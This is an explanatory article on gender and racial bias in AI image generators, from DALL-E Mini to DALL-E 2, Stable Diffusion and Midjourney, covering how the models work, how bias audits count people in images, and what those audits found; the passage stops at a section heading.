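# Occupational and racial bias in AI image generators, from DALL-E Mini to later high-fidelity systems

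## How image generators draw people and how an audit measures them

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt such as "a photo of an engineer" names a job but not a gender or race. The generator still has to give the person a particular appearance, and patterns in who appears emerge over many pictures. DALL-E Mini, a small free model that spread through social media in 2022, was one of the first generators to reach a mass audience. Researchers who tested it found that it drew many occupations as all men or all women, and almost everyone as white. Later generators make far more realistic pictures. Whether they also draw a wider range of people depends partly on how they produce the pictures and partly on how researchers count the people in them.

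### How DALL-E Mini makes a picture

Boris Dayma, a machine-learning consultant in Houston, and his collaborators built the first version of DALL-E Mini in the summer of 2021, at a hackathon that Google ran with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. They wanted to reproduce OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, with far less hardware, and training took three days. Their technical report, Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, puts the model at about 0.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), 27 times fewer than DALL-E.

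In DALL-E Mini, a language network called the BART encoder turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses them to build the picture as a sequence of 256 image tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary of 16,384. Each token stands for roughly one square in a 16-by-16 grid. At every position, the decoder assigns a probability to each possible code and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A third network, the VQGAN, converts the finished sequence into a 256-by-256-pixel image.

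In an optional last step, CLIP, a network from OpenAI, scores how well each picture fits the text. The makers used it to keep the best 8 pictures out of every 128. This selection can increase bias. If 26 of the 128 pictures of an engineer show women, and CLIP scores men in hard hats even slightly higher, all 8 pictures kept can show men. Dayma and his collaborators listed CLIP's scoring among the possible sources of bias in their system.

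For training, the makers combined three collections of captioned images: Conceptual Captions (3 million), Conceptual 12M (12 million) and 2 million pictures from YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photos. Those nominal sizes add up to 17 million, but the makers report using about 15 million. All the captions were in English.

DALL·E Mini's developers wrote that "faces and people in general are not generated properly." The VQGAN had already been trained on ImageNet, a photo collection in which people appear infrequently, and about 20 hours of further training did little to improve faces. The developers also wrote that the poor faces made it difficult to study the model's biases in detail, though Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card* warned of stereotyped output.

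DALL-E Mini is not an OpenAI product. It has been called Craiyon since 2022, after OpenAI asked Dayma to rename it, as The Decoder's *DALL-E mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now* reported. DALL-E Mega is the largest version of the same model, and Dayma was still training it in June 2022. The public web app was called "dalle-mini" but used both versions, so a test of the app from that summer may not reflect the small 2021 model. The Decoder reports that the system that went viral was trained on about 30 million images, twice the figure for 2021. The similarly named minDALL-E is a different model, made by the South Korean company Kakao Brain, so results for it are not direct evidence about Dayma's.

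### Diffusion and guidance

Stable Diffusion and many other later generators work by diffusion instead of predicting tokens in sequence. In training, a program adds varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from each noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts part of it, and repeats these steps a few dozen times until an image is left. The starting noise is random, so here too each run gives a different result.

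Plain diffusion tends to follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training the caption is now and then left blank, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt (the conditional prediction) and without one (the unconditional prediction). At every step of generation the program combines the two:

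guided prediction = unconditional prediction + w × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)

The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes, and the weight w sets how far to push in that direction. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction, and above 1 it overshoots on purpose. The default is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4 for FLUX.2, a newer open model. (Ho and Salimans count from a different zero, so their weight is always one lower than the w used here.)

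A higher weight improves the match to the prompt and reduces variety, for the same reason. In an idealised reading of the formula, which Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, set out, the chance of a given picture is proportional to

P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)^w

The first factor is how likely the picture is without a prompt, and the second is how well the prompt fits it. Raising the second factor to a power w greater than 1 exaggerates small differences in fit. If a model draws men and women equally often without a prompt, but "engineer" fits a picture of a man four times as well as a picture of a woman, the odds at w = 1 are 4 to 1, or 80% men. With the same network, they rise to 16 to 1, or 94% men, at w = 2 and to 256 to 1, or 99.6% men, at w = 4. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes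 the general effect, in which guidance concentrates the output on the most common kinds of picture and suppresses the rare ones.

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet pictures with two standard scores. The Inception score mainly rewards pictures that an image classifier recognises with confidence. The Fréchet distance compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, so it rises when some kinds of picture are missing. Raising w from 1.1 to 5 improved the Inception score from 66 to 260 but worsened the Fréchet distance from 1.6 to 26. Ho and Salimans warned that the lost variety could do harm where some groups are already scarce in the data.

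Fidelity is how realistic and detailed a picture is, and variety is how much the pictures in a set differ. Nine flawless portraits of similar-looking men have high fidelity and almost no variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that general variety scores fall on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5. These scores respond to poses and backgrounds as well as to people, so they can't show on their own how demographically varied a set is. For example, a set can have varied backgrounds even if every figure in it is a man.

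Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of guidance weight on gender directly in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generating faces for 33 occupations at five weights. On FLUX.2, changing only the weight produced an average gap of 15.9 points between the highest and lowest percentage of women for an occupation. The direction of the shift depends on what the model draws without a prompt. On FLUX.2, a higher weight tended to reduce the share of women in jobs drawn as less than about 63% women and increase it in jobs above that level. A job that the model draws as 55% women can therefore drift towards men. Guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96% of the FLUX.2 tests on mostly male jobs and 40% of those on mostly female jobs. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75% and 71%.

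DALL-E Mini's makers adopted the same technique, although their model is not a diffusion model. In a Twitter thread, Dayma (2022) described "super conditioning", which applies the formula above to the decoder's scores for the next image token. He noted that a higher setting should make images match the prompt better "but with a lower diversity".

Guidance is a possible cause of uniform output in both old and new generators, but it does not by itself explain any audit result, because the weight can only exaggerate a tendency the network already has. Rahman and colleagues show how much these tendencies differ between prompts. Across one range of weights, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew lawyers as mostly masculine and librarians as mostly feminine, while results for a lead scientist in lab coat and goggles were near parity. Auditors who test only one weight cannot tell how much of their result comes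 from the network and how much from the setting.

### The four steps of an audit

In a bias audit, researchers send prompts to a generator, collect a sample of pictures, label the people in them and compare the counts with a benchmark. Their choices at each step can change the result.

Prompts should name the job and nothing else about the person. *Visuelle Darstellungen von MINT-Berufen durch Bildgeneratoren* (Breuer and Keil, 2024), a German study of DALL-E Mini, used English prompts because German job titles usually mark gender. Even neutral wording can affect the results. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) used five phrasings for each of 20 occupations, such as "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a", and found that the percentage of men for one job typically varied by around 10 points or more across phrasings.

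An audit's sample size determines how strong its evidence is. Breuer and Keil had nine pictures per job, the number DALL-E Mini returned for each prompt. A generator that draws women 10% of the time will produce only men in more than a third of such sets, and one that draws women 28% of the time will do so in about one set in twenty. A set of nine men is therefore weak evidence about one job, though the same result across many jobs is much stronger. Gupta and Brown had 100 pictures per job and model, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

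People or software then label the figures. A generated figure has no identity, so the label records perceived gender or perceived race, meaning the category that a labeller assigns from cues such as hair, clothing and skin tone. Breuer and Keil made this explicit by coding figures as "female-constructed" instead of "female". Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, which also makes mistakes.

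An audit compares the generated pictures with a benchmark distribution. Many audits use US labour statistics; others use an equal split or the results of an image search. The choice matters because a generator can match a lopsided workforce exactly and still be far from an equal split. Official job categories do not always fit the prompt. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to average the figures for janitors, about 29% of whom are women, and for maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are women.

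### Three measures

The basic measure is the female share: the number of images labelled female, divided by the number labelled female or male, for one prompt. Gupta and Brown build two further measures on the percentages:

- Stereotype score = |male percentage − 50|. It runs from 0, for an even balance, to 50, when every figure has the same perceived gender.
- Amplification gap = female percentage in the images − female percentage in the workforce. It is in percentage points, and a negative value means that the images show fewer women than the job employs.

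Suppose an audit generates 100 pictures of an invented occupation, map restorer. The labeller marks 24 as women and 72 as men, and cannot decide on 4. The female share is 24 / 96, or 25%. The male percentage is 75, so the stereotype score is 25. If women make up 40% of real map restorers, the amplification gap is 25 − 40 = −15 points. If they make up only 10%, the same pictures give a gap of +15. The stereotype score is 25 in both cases because it does not depend on the makeup of the workforce.

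An auditor can also calculate the gap for race by subtracting the white percentage of a workforce from the white percentage of the images. The stereotype score doesn't work for race in the same way, because it assumes two categories and a midpoint of 50. Audits of race mostly report plain percentages for each perceived group.

The stereotype score has another blind spot, which matters for the whole comparison between DALL-E Mini and its successors. It ignores which gender dominates. Consider two invented models and two jobs, with the US workforce figures that Gupta and Brown use (16% women among engineers, 87% among nurses):

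| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Female share, engineer | 10% | 10% |
| Female share, nurse | 90% | 10% |
| Stereotype score, each job | 40 | 40 |
| Women across both jobs | 50% | 10% |
| Amplification gap, engineer | −6 | −6 |
| Amplification gap, nurse | +3 | −77 |

Model A shows occupational sorting. It draws people in one job almost always as men and people in the other almost always as women, and women make up half of its figures overall. Model B shows a male default, with men in most images even for a job that women mostly hold. Both models have the same stereotype score.

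Real models can also have similar average stereotype scores but differ on other measures. Gupta and Brown report average scores of 28.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 29.1 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the oldest and newest of the four generations they tested. But men appear in 77% of the older model's images and 70% of the newer one's, and the average amplification gap shrinks from −27 points to −20.

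## What the audits of DALL-E Mini found

The first complaints about DALL-E Mini came from people trying it out. In a LinkedIn post, Dand (2022) described entering "expert", "data scientist" and "computer scientist" over a weekend and getting a distorted white man in every picture. Journalists ran similar tests. In *That AI Image Generator Is Spitting Out Some Awfully Racist Stuff* (2022), Futurism noted a warning under the tool that its results might "reinforce or exacerbate societal biases", then tried a series of prompts, some of them outdated racist terms. The AI Incident Database groups several of these reports under *Incident 262*.

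Such tests are stronger evidence than they appear, at least for the prompts involved. The app returned nine pictures for each prompt, so if Dand ran her three prompts once each, she saw 27 men. A generator that drew women in a fifth of its pictures for those prompts would produce 27 men in a row about once in 400 tries. But people tend to post the results that shock them, and readers can't tell how many ordinary results they left out. A handful of posts can show that a pattern exists for some prompts, but not how common it is across jobs.

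The model's developers had noticed these biases too. Hugging Face's model card, which Dayma wrote with nine others, reports that the people in the pictures tended to look white and that people of colour were underrepresented. Some pictures also showed white people in positions of privilege over people of colour. The card attributes this to the training pictures all having English descriptions, which left "white and Western culture asserted as a default". It mentions occupational stereotypes but contains no counts, and its writers said that the extent of the biases had "yet to be fully documented". Breuer and Keil cite the developers' own evaluation, in which engineers and construction workers were shown almost exclusively as white men.

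### Men's jobs and women's jobs

The main systematic study is *Investigating Gender and Racial Biases in DALL-E Mini Images*, by Cheong, Abedin and colleagues (2024). They entered job titles, labelled the figures in the images and compared the results with data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Breuer and Keil describe the labels as man, woman or undefined for perceived gender, and white or non-white for perceived race. For dozens of occupations, the images showed only men or only women; pilots, builders and plumbers, for example, were all men.

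Many real jobs employ a mixture of men and women, so the female share of the workforce varies widely across occupations. In DALL-E Mini's images, the female shares cluster near 0% and near 100%. This two-peaked (bimodal) distribution is the pattern produced by occupational sorting, in which some jobs are shown as almost entirely male and others as almost entirely female. A pure male default would produce only the peak near 0%.

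The gender split in DALL-E Mini's images did not always match the real workforce. Waiters, bakers, accountants, biologists, poets and judges all have a high share of women in US statistics, but DALL-E Mini drew a lower share in each case. "Waiter" is a poor test because English has a separate word for a woman who does the job, but "judge" and "biologist" are gender-neutral.

Five members of the same team reused the method in a study of religion. Alfano, Abedin and colleagues (2024), in *Now you see me, now you don't*, ran the model in an online notebook, recorded its exact version (a release of DALL-E Mega) and requested ten pictures for each of 60 prompts. Three people labelled each picture separately, and the majority label was used. They marked a figure as "indistinct" unless they could clearly identify its gender. Despite the blurred faces, they mostly agreed. Fleiss's kappa (where 0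 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement) was between 0.62 and 0.91 for four of the five adjectives tested. It was 0.45 for "spiritual", largely because the labellers could not agree on whether figures in a lotus pose were Hindu, Buddhist or neither.

None of these prompts named a job, yet many still produced a single gender. "Holy person" gave only men and "holy people" only women, while "spiritual person" gave only women and "spiritual people" only men. Workforce statistics could not explain these reversals. Six of the ten prompts that combined an adjective with "person" or "people" gave one gender only. Many of the "devout" pictures looked like glamour shots or dating profiles, and Alfano and colleagues suggest that the model had converged on one way of showing devout people and lost the alternatives. If it handled short prompts in general this way, stereotypes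 about a job may have determined which gender it showed, while the uniformity had a broader cause, such as guidance.

### A DALL-E 2 study that used DALL-E Mini

The results in *Gender stereotypes in AI-generated images* (García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro, 2023) are evidence about DALL-E Mini, not OpenAI's DALL-E 2, although the researchers say they studied DALL-E 2 and describe it as a mini version of DALL-E. Their methods section gives the web address of the DALL-E Mini app, and the nine pictures per query and distorted faces they describe also fit that tool.

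In October and November 2022, two coders each entered the same 37 job titles into DALL-E Mini, which gave 18 pictures per job and 666 in total. The pictures showed only men for fourteen jobs and only women for eight, so 22 of the 37 jobs (59%) were shown with a single gender. The women-only jobs were nurse, maid, primary teacher, secondary teacher, singer, tailor, hotel manager and secretary. The hotel managers were all young women at a reception desk, which suggests that the model was drawing receptionists.

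Pictures of several other jobs showed nearly all men or nearly all women. Farmers, scientists and street vendors were each 94% men (17 of 18 pictures), and university lecturers were 88% women. Doctors (77% men) and lawyers (72% men) were more mixed, and writers were evenly split.

These counts have some problems. García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro list bankers among the all-male jobs but elsewhere put them at 94% men. They describe cooks as 100% men but leave them off the all-male list. Some prompts also contained gendered words, such as "maid" and "actor/actress". These problems change the total by only a few jobs, so they don't affect the overall result much.

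The 59% is a poor estimate for jobs in general, though, because García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro took their list from earlier research on gender stereotypes, which had picked out jobs with a marked gender bias. They also claim a 5% margin of error for the 666 pictures, but it does not apply to any single job. If none of a job's 18 pictures shows a woman, the true female share could still be as high as about 15%.

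They also argue that the generator stereotypes more than people do, because human subjects in an earlier study strongly stereotyped only 35% of the jobs. This comparison is weak because the earlier study tested what adolescents in Uganda knew about gender stereotypes, while the audit counted men and women in pictures.

### One number for uniformity

Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, were mainly interested in what happens when users add ethical instructions to a prompt. They also ran plain prompts such as "a photo of a lawyer" for comparison, and summed up the results in a single score:

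diversity score = sum over jobs of |men − women| ÷ sum over jobs of (men + women)

A higher score means less diversity, despite the score's name. The score is 0 if every job is balanced by gender and 1 if every job shows only one gender. Like the stereotype score, it ignores which gender is more common.

DALL-E Mini scored 0.90 on the plain job prompts, which corresponds to a 95-to-5 split in a typical job, or a stereotype score of 45 out of 50. Stable Diffusion scored 0.84 in the same test.

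CLIP assigned the labels used to calculate the 0.90 score. On a subset that people also labelled, it agreed with them about gender only 78% to 85% of the time. If CLIP had flipped 15% of the labels at random, even a generator that showed only one gender for each job would have scored no higher than about 0.70, so the errors were probably not random. CLIP may have used the job as a clue to the gender, which would raise the score. Bansal and colleagues also had people label the pictures for two jobs, police officer and doctor, and DALL-E Mini scored 1 on both.

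García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro, by contrast, found women in 23% of their pictures of doctors. The two results can both be right, because Bansal and colleagues generated pictures in sets of nine, and a generator that draws women 23% of the time will produce nine men in about one set out of ten.

The similarly named minDALL-E scored 0.68 on the plain prompts, noticeably better than DALL-E Mini. Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) compared 26 generators in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* and singled out minDALL-E as one of the strongest on bias. Anyone who confuses the two names would think DALL-E Mini did well.

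### Twenty technical and scientific jobs

Breuer and Keil's audit is the easiest to check because they published counts for each job. They chose five jobs each from mathematics, computing, natural science and technology, and compared the pictures with workforce figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Zippia, a careers website. The table converts their percentages back into numbers of pictures.

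| Job | Women in workforce | Women in 9 pictures | People of colour in workforce | People of colour in 9 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 36.8% | 0 | 40.6% | 0 |
| Accountant | 57% | 3 | 26.6% | 0 |
| Supply chain manager | 21.4% | 3 | 34.1% | 0 |
| Business mathematician | 40.8% | 0 | 37.6% | 0 |
| Maths teacher | 53% | 4 | 28% | 0 |
| Software engineer | 20.2% | 0 | 45.4% | 1 |
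| Computer scientist | 21.2% | 0 | 35.8% | 0 |
| IT project manager | 33.6% | 0 | 32.3% | 0 |
| Web developer | 19.4% | 0 | 15.8% | 0 |
| System administrator | 16.7% | 0 | 26.8% | 0 |
| Biologist | 55% | 5 | 15.4% | 2 |
| Chemist | 36% | 5 | 35.3% | 2 |
| Physicist | 16.1% | 0 | 26.6% | 0 |
| Nurse | 87.4% | 9 | 27.4% | 2 |
| Pharmacist | 57.8% | 6 | 31.5% | 0 |
| Engineer | 13.7% | 0 | 32.1% | 0 |
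| Electrician | 2.9% | 0 | 12.7% | 0 |
| Mechanical engineer | 10.1% | 0 | 21.1% | 0 |
| Architect | 23.3% | 0 | 34.4% | 0 |
| Industrial technician | 13.3% | 0 | 33.2% | 0 |

The pictures showed only men for thirteen jobs, only women for one (nurse) and a mix for six. Women appeared in 35 of the 180 pictures, and the other 145 showed only men. Breuer and Keil sometimes contradict these figures in their text. For instance, they write that women are completely absent from the mathematical jobs, but the table shows women among the accountants, supply chain managers and maths teachers. The table is more reliable because its rows add up to the totals they give.

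If DALL-E Mini had matched the workforce in every job, about 57 of the 180 pictures would have shown women. The entire shortfall comes from the thirteen jobs for which it drew only men. In those jobs, women make up 21% of the workforce on average. In the other seven, women are 52.5% of the workforce on average and 55.6% of the figures in the pictures, so DALL-E Mini slightly overrepresented them.

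The pictures generally included women only for jobs in which women make up about half the workforce or more. All five jobs with a female majority had women in their pictures, while thirteen of the fifteen with a male majority had none. The two exceptions were chemists and supply chain managers. This again looks like occupational sorting, but the list could hardly have shown a second peak because it contains only one job that women dominate as heavily as men dominate engineering.

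Breuer and Keil's table gives 0.77 on Bansal and colleagues' score, compared with 0.90 in Bansal and colleagues' own study. The jobs and labelling methods differ too much to draw conclusions from the gap. For biologists, Cheong and colleagues found that DALL-E Mini drew a smaller share of women than the workforce contains, but Breuer and Keil got five women in nine pictures, almost exactly the real share. Nine pictures are too few to settle which finding is more accurate.

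### How much nine pictures can show

With the workforce figures in the table, it is possible to work out how strong the evidence is for each all-male job. If each picture is an independent draw from a generator that matches the workforce, then

chance of no women in nine pictures = (1 − female share)^9

Women make up 20.2% of software engineers, so a generator that matched the workforce would still produce nine men in nine images about 13% of the time (0.798^9). The nine male software engineers are therefore weak evidence of bias. For electricians, 2.9% of whom are women, the chance is 77%, so an all-male set is expected. The nine male statisticians are much stronger evidence, because women make up 36.8% of that workforce and a generator that matched it would produce no women less than 2% of the time.

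If a generator matched the workforce, the chance of an all-male set would be 13% for software engineers, 12% for computer scientists, 2.5% for IT project managers, 14% for web developers and 19% for system administrators. Multiplied together, these give a chance of about one in 90,000 of drawing no women in any of the five computing jobs. For the five technology jobs, the chance is about one in 500, which is less extreme because few women work in those jobs.

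The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent. If the app used CLIP to pick the best pictures from a larger batch, as its makers did in their own tests, users could have seen all-male sets more often than the underlying network alone would produce them.

The pictures don't match the workforce, but they also don't prove that DALL-E Mini never drew women in these jobs. None of the 45 pictures for the computing jobs shows a woman, yet the true average share of women could still be as high as about 6%. "Uniform" is therefore a fair description only if it means nearly all.

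### Race

The results for race are more lopsided. Breuer and Keil labelled people of colour in only 7 of their 180 pictures, when matching the workforce would have required about 53. Sixteen of the 20 jobs had no people of colour, and the other four each had them in at most two of nine pictures.

DALL-E Mini depicted some jobs as men's and others as women's, but Breuer and Keil found no job for which it drew mostly people of colour. It drew white people by default in almost every job. In twelve jobs, covering 108 pictures, every figure was a white man.

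The evidence for any single job is again limited. People of colour make up 15.8% of web developers, so a generator that matched the workforce would show none in nine pictures about 20% of the time. For engineers, 32.1% of whom are people of colour, this would happen 3% of the time. But a total of seven people of colour across all 180 pictures is far too low to be explained by chance.

Other audits also suggest racial bias, but in less detail. Breuer and Keil cite Cheong and colleagues as finding both racial and gender bias in job pictures. Bansal and colleagues had people label images of police officers and doctors, and the labellers put every figure they could classify in the same skin-colour group. They did so for Stable Diffusion and minDALL-E too. García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro did not count race systematically, but they described most of the figures as Western.

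The exceptions included the street vendors, who looked Indian or Asian, and two of the religious leaders, who appeared to be Black. When the coders typed "actor actress" with a space instead of a slash, the pictures changed from mostly Western women to dark-skinned women in Indian clothing. DALL-E Mini could evidently produce people of colour when the prompt did not name a race, but in these examples it did so for particular roles and wordings.

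The labels also limit what these studies can show, because they put Black, Asian and Indigenous people in a single category, either "non-white" or "people of colour". A generator could draw a realistic total for that category while leaving out one of the groups. Breuer and Keil's sample had only seven figures in this category, so splitting them further would have told them very little.

Weak evidence suggests that the pattern continued after DALL-E Mini was renamed Craiyon. In a student project, *Assessing AI Model Bias in Depictions of Gender and Racial Diversity*, Immordino, Jabar and Mckenzie (2024) compared Craiyon's pictures of jobs such as mathematician, construction worker and accountant with US labour statistics and found that the pictures overrepresented white people and men. A student test of a few jobs cannot show whether the bias had grown or shrunk since 2022, and the service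 could have replaced its model without changing its name.

### Asking for a woman or a Black person

Breuer and Keil tested whether women and people of colour were missing because DALL-E Mini could not draw them in these jobs. They named these groups in the prompt, using one job from each of their four fields. "Engineer" had produced nine white men, but "Black female engineer" produced only women of colour. "Female physicist" and "Person of Color who is an accountant" had similar results.

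The new pictures also differed in how they portrayed the engineers. Many of the Black female engineers posed and smiled at the viewer, as in a stock photo, and Breuer and Keil objected that the pictures did not show them at work or using their skills. Someone counting only perceived gender and race would record this prompt as a complete success and miss that difference.

For the prompt "computer scientist who is a woman", DALL-E Mini mistakenly drew laboratory scientists, showing women in white coats and safety goggles next to computers. It had apparently combined "scientist who is a woman" with "computer". Breuer and Keil suggest that the training data may have contained too few pictures of women in computing, or that the model may have learned the wrong associations between the words.

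These prompts show that the network produced all-male and all-white sets mostly by default, since it could produce other people when the prompt specified them. But users had to know that the default was skewed and then specify a gender and race, and for computer scientists, the images still did not show the right job.

### Whether such a tool should be released

According to Breuer and Keil, Cheong and colleagues also questioned whether companies and developers should release biased products to the public at all. The argument depends on the pictures doing some harm once they circulate.

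Alfano and colleagues describe one way this could happen, drawing on the social theorist Cristina Bicchieri. People judge what is appropriate partly from what they see around them. When what they see conflicts with their idea of how things ought to be, and nobody challenges it, their idea slowly shifts towards it. If generated pictures became common enough, a skewed set of them could gradually change what people regard as normal. Alfano and colleagues were writing about religion, but the same reasoning applies to jobs. Breuer and Keil worry about a more direct effect, that women and people of colour will learn from such tools, and from news reports about them, that the technology sector does not welcome them.

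Neither study measured how the pictures affected viewers. Alfano and colleagues accepted that people still used DALL-E Mini and similar tools mainly as curiosities, so the pictures did not yet meet the condition of being everywhere. The case against releasing DALL-E Mini in 2022 therefore rested mostly on what would follow if later tools had the same defaults and many more serious uses.

As precautions, DALL-E Mini's makers restricted its intended uses to research and personal consumption, put a warning under the app and recommended a more diverse training set for future work. The warning did not change the images. Breuer and Keil consider this kind of effort insufficient and want developers to involve ethics teams from the humanities throughout development. Because the makers had published the model, Alfano and colleagues could run it themselves and record exactly which version they had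 tested.

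## Audits of DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, 2022 to 2024

Three generators that could draw convincing faces came out in 2022: OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in April, the subscription service Midjourney in July and the open model Stable Diffusion in August. Newer versions have replaced the ones researchers tested, so these audits are a poor guide to current tools. But they show what happened to the patterns of bias found in DALL-E Mini when image generators first became much more realistic.

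Better-rendered faces made the pictures easier to label. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, Naik and Nushi (2023) had crowd workers and face-analysis software label pictures of people in different jobs. Across jobs, the workers' and software's gender results had a correlation of at least 0.99, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly in line. For the percentage of white people, the correlation was just under 0.9. Naik and Nushi could not check the software on groups other than white and Black because the generators drew too few people from those groups.

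Automated labelling let audits grow from hundreds of pictures to many thousands. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) looked at posture and expression as well as the numbers of men and women. *Bias in Generative AI* (Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues, 2024) compared three tools on more than a thousand occupations. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), the largest audit, introduced a measure of variety that does not require anyone to assign a gender or race to a picture.

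| Audit | Generators | Pictures of jobs | Method of classifying people | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and Nushi | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1 | About 4,300, for 43 jobs | Majority vote of three crowd workers | US labour statistics, Google Images |
| *Smiling Women Pitching Down* | DALL-E 2 | 15,300, for 153 jobs | Computer vision | US labour statistics, Google Images |
| Zhou and colleagues | Midjourney, DALL-E 2, a retrained Stable Diffusion | About 8,000, for 1,016 jobs | Face++ (gender), DeepFace (race) | Equal split, US labour statistics, Google Images |
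| Luccioni and colleagues | DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 | About 92,000, for 146 jobs | Visual similarity, with automatic captions as a second method | US labour statistics |

### Gender by occupation

Naik and Nushi found that DALL-E 2 produced almost no images of women as chief executives or computer programmers, while nearly all of Stable Diffusion's nurses and housekeepers were women. They examined 50 pictures per job from each model, so these extremes are more convincing than similar results from DALL-E Mini's sets of nine. If none of 50 pictures shows a woman, the true share of women in the model's output for that job is probably below 6%.

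The share of women in the pictures was within 5 percentage points of their share of the US workforce for only eight of the 43 jobs with DALL-E 2 and seven with Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 showed too few women as technical writers, opticians, bartenders and bus drivers, and too many as primary school teachers, telemarketers and customer service representatives. But jobs with a higher share of women in the workforce generally had a higher share in both models' pictures too. The correlation between the two shares was 0.84 for DALL-E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion.

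Stable Diffusion also contradicted the stereotype for some jobs, showing a higher share of women among pilots and police officers than those jobs employ. For the plain prompt "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's figures were men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's were women. The wording could account for some of this difference, because Naik and Nushi asked DALL-E 2 for "a portrait of" each subject and Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" it, having chosen the phrase that gave clearer faces in each model.

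*Smiling Women Pitching Down* reports occupational sorting in DALL-E 2 in a larger sample of 100 pictures per job. Compared with the workforce, DALL-E 2 drew too few women in mostly male fields and too many in mostly female ones. The bias was stronger than in Google Images results for the same jobs.

Zhou and colleagues mainly report averages across all jobs. Women made up 23% of the people in Midjourney's pictures, 35% in Stable Diffusion's and 42% in DALL-E 2's, compared with 46.8% of US workers and 44.5% of the people in Google Images results. Midjourney showed only men in 52% of its pictures. Zhou and colleagues write in their main text that DALL-E 2 also showed only men about half the time, but in their supplement they attribute this to Stable Diffusion, with 46%.

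An average like this cannot distinguish a male default from occupational sorting. It also gives a job with a few thousand workers the same weight as one with millions. The workforce figure counts every worker once, so the gap between the two is only a rough measure of amplification. The breakdown by the level of training a job requires is more informative. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew more men than women at all five levels. DALL-E 2 drew more women than men at the highest level, which includes pharmacists, lawyers and astronomers. Women make up 59% of real workers at that level.

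### Race

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion still generated mostly white people by default, with at least 70% of each model's pictures for "person" showing someone white. DALL-E 2 generated no Black people for 72% of the jobs that Naik and Nushi tested, and Stable Diffusion generated none for 37%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because about 12.6% of US workers are Black, and a generator that matched this figure would leave Black people out of only about one in 800 sets of 50 pictures.

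The racial makeup of the pictures also matched that of the real workforce much less closely than the gender makeup did. The correlation for the percentage of Black people was 0.30 for DALL-E 2 and 0.51 for Stable Diffusion. For the percentage of white people, it was 0.18 for DALL-E 2 and 0.20 for Stable Diffusion.

Part of the reason is that the models departed sharply from the white default for some jobs. DALL-E 2 drew white people as childcare workers, nurses, housekeepers and announcers at less than half their share of the workforce. Stable Diffusion did the same for childcare workers, housekeepers and construction workers, and it overrepresented Black people among childcare workers by 48 percentage points. Breuer and Keil had found no job for which DALL-E Mini drew mostly people of colour. The newer models therefore showed some occupational sorting by race, mostly placing people of colour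 in care work and manual work. Racial totals across all jobs would hide this, because the overrepresentation of Black people in childcare would partly offset their underrepresentation elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues found that Black people made up 9% of the people in Midjourney's portraits, 5% in Stable Diffusion's and 2% in DALL-E 2's. The figure for Google Images results was 5.4%. Midjourney and DALL-E 2 drew mostly white people for jobs at every level of required preparation.

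DeepFace labelled more than half of the faces in Zhou and colleagues' Stable Diffusion pictures as Asian, unlike the pattern above. The researchers used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion retrained to make more realistic pictures, and they suggest that its training data may be partly responsible. Their figures of 35% for women and 5% for Black people therefore apply to Realistic Vision, and the original Stable Diffusion may behave differently.

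### Naming a gender or race

Breuer and Keil had shown that DALL-E Mini could draw women and people of colour when the prompt specified them. Naik and Nushi ran a similar test, generating 250 pictures per prompt and labelling them with software. DALL-E 2's pictures mostly matched the prompt, though about 5% of those for prompts such as "male childcare worker" showed women. Stable Diffusion was less reliable, producing women in 60% of its pictures for "male administrative assistant" and 53% for "male receptionist", and men in 24% for "female police officer".

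Adding one attribute to a prompt sometimes changed another. DALL-E 2 drew announcers mostly as men, and when Naik and Nushi asked for a "female announcer", it drew mostly East Asian women. Pictures also tended to score as less realistic when the prompt asked for the rarer gender for the job. Naik and Nushi measured realism by the Fréchet distance between the generated pictures and image-search results. This distance also rises when a set lacks variety, so the individual pictures of women announcers may have been as realistic as those of men.

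According to Naik and Nushi's summary, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) also found that Stable Diffusion linked some social groups to poverty and malnourishment, and that neither carefully written prompts nor DALL-E's safeguards removed such associations.

### Smiles, posture and age

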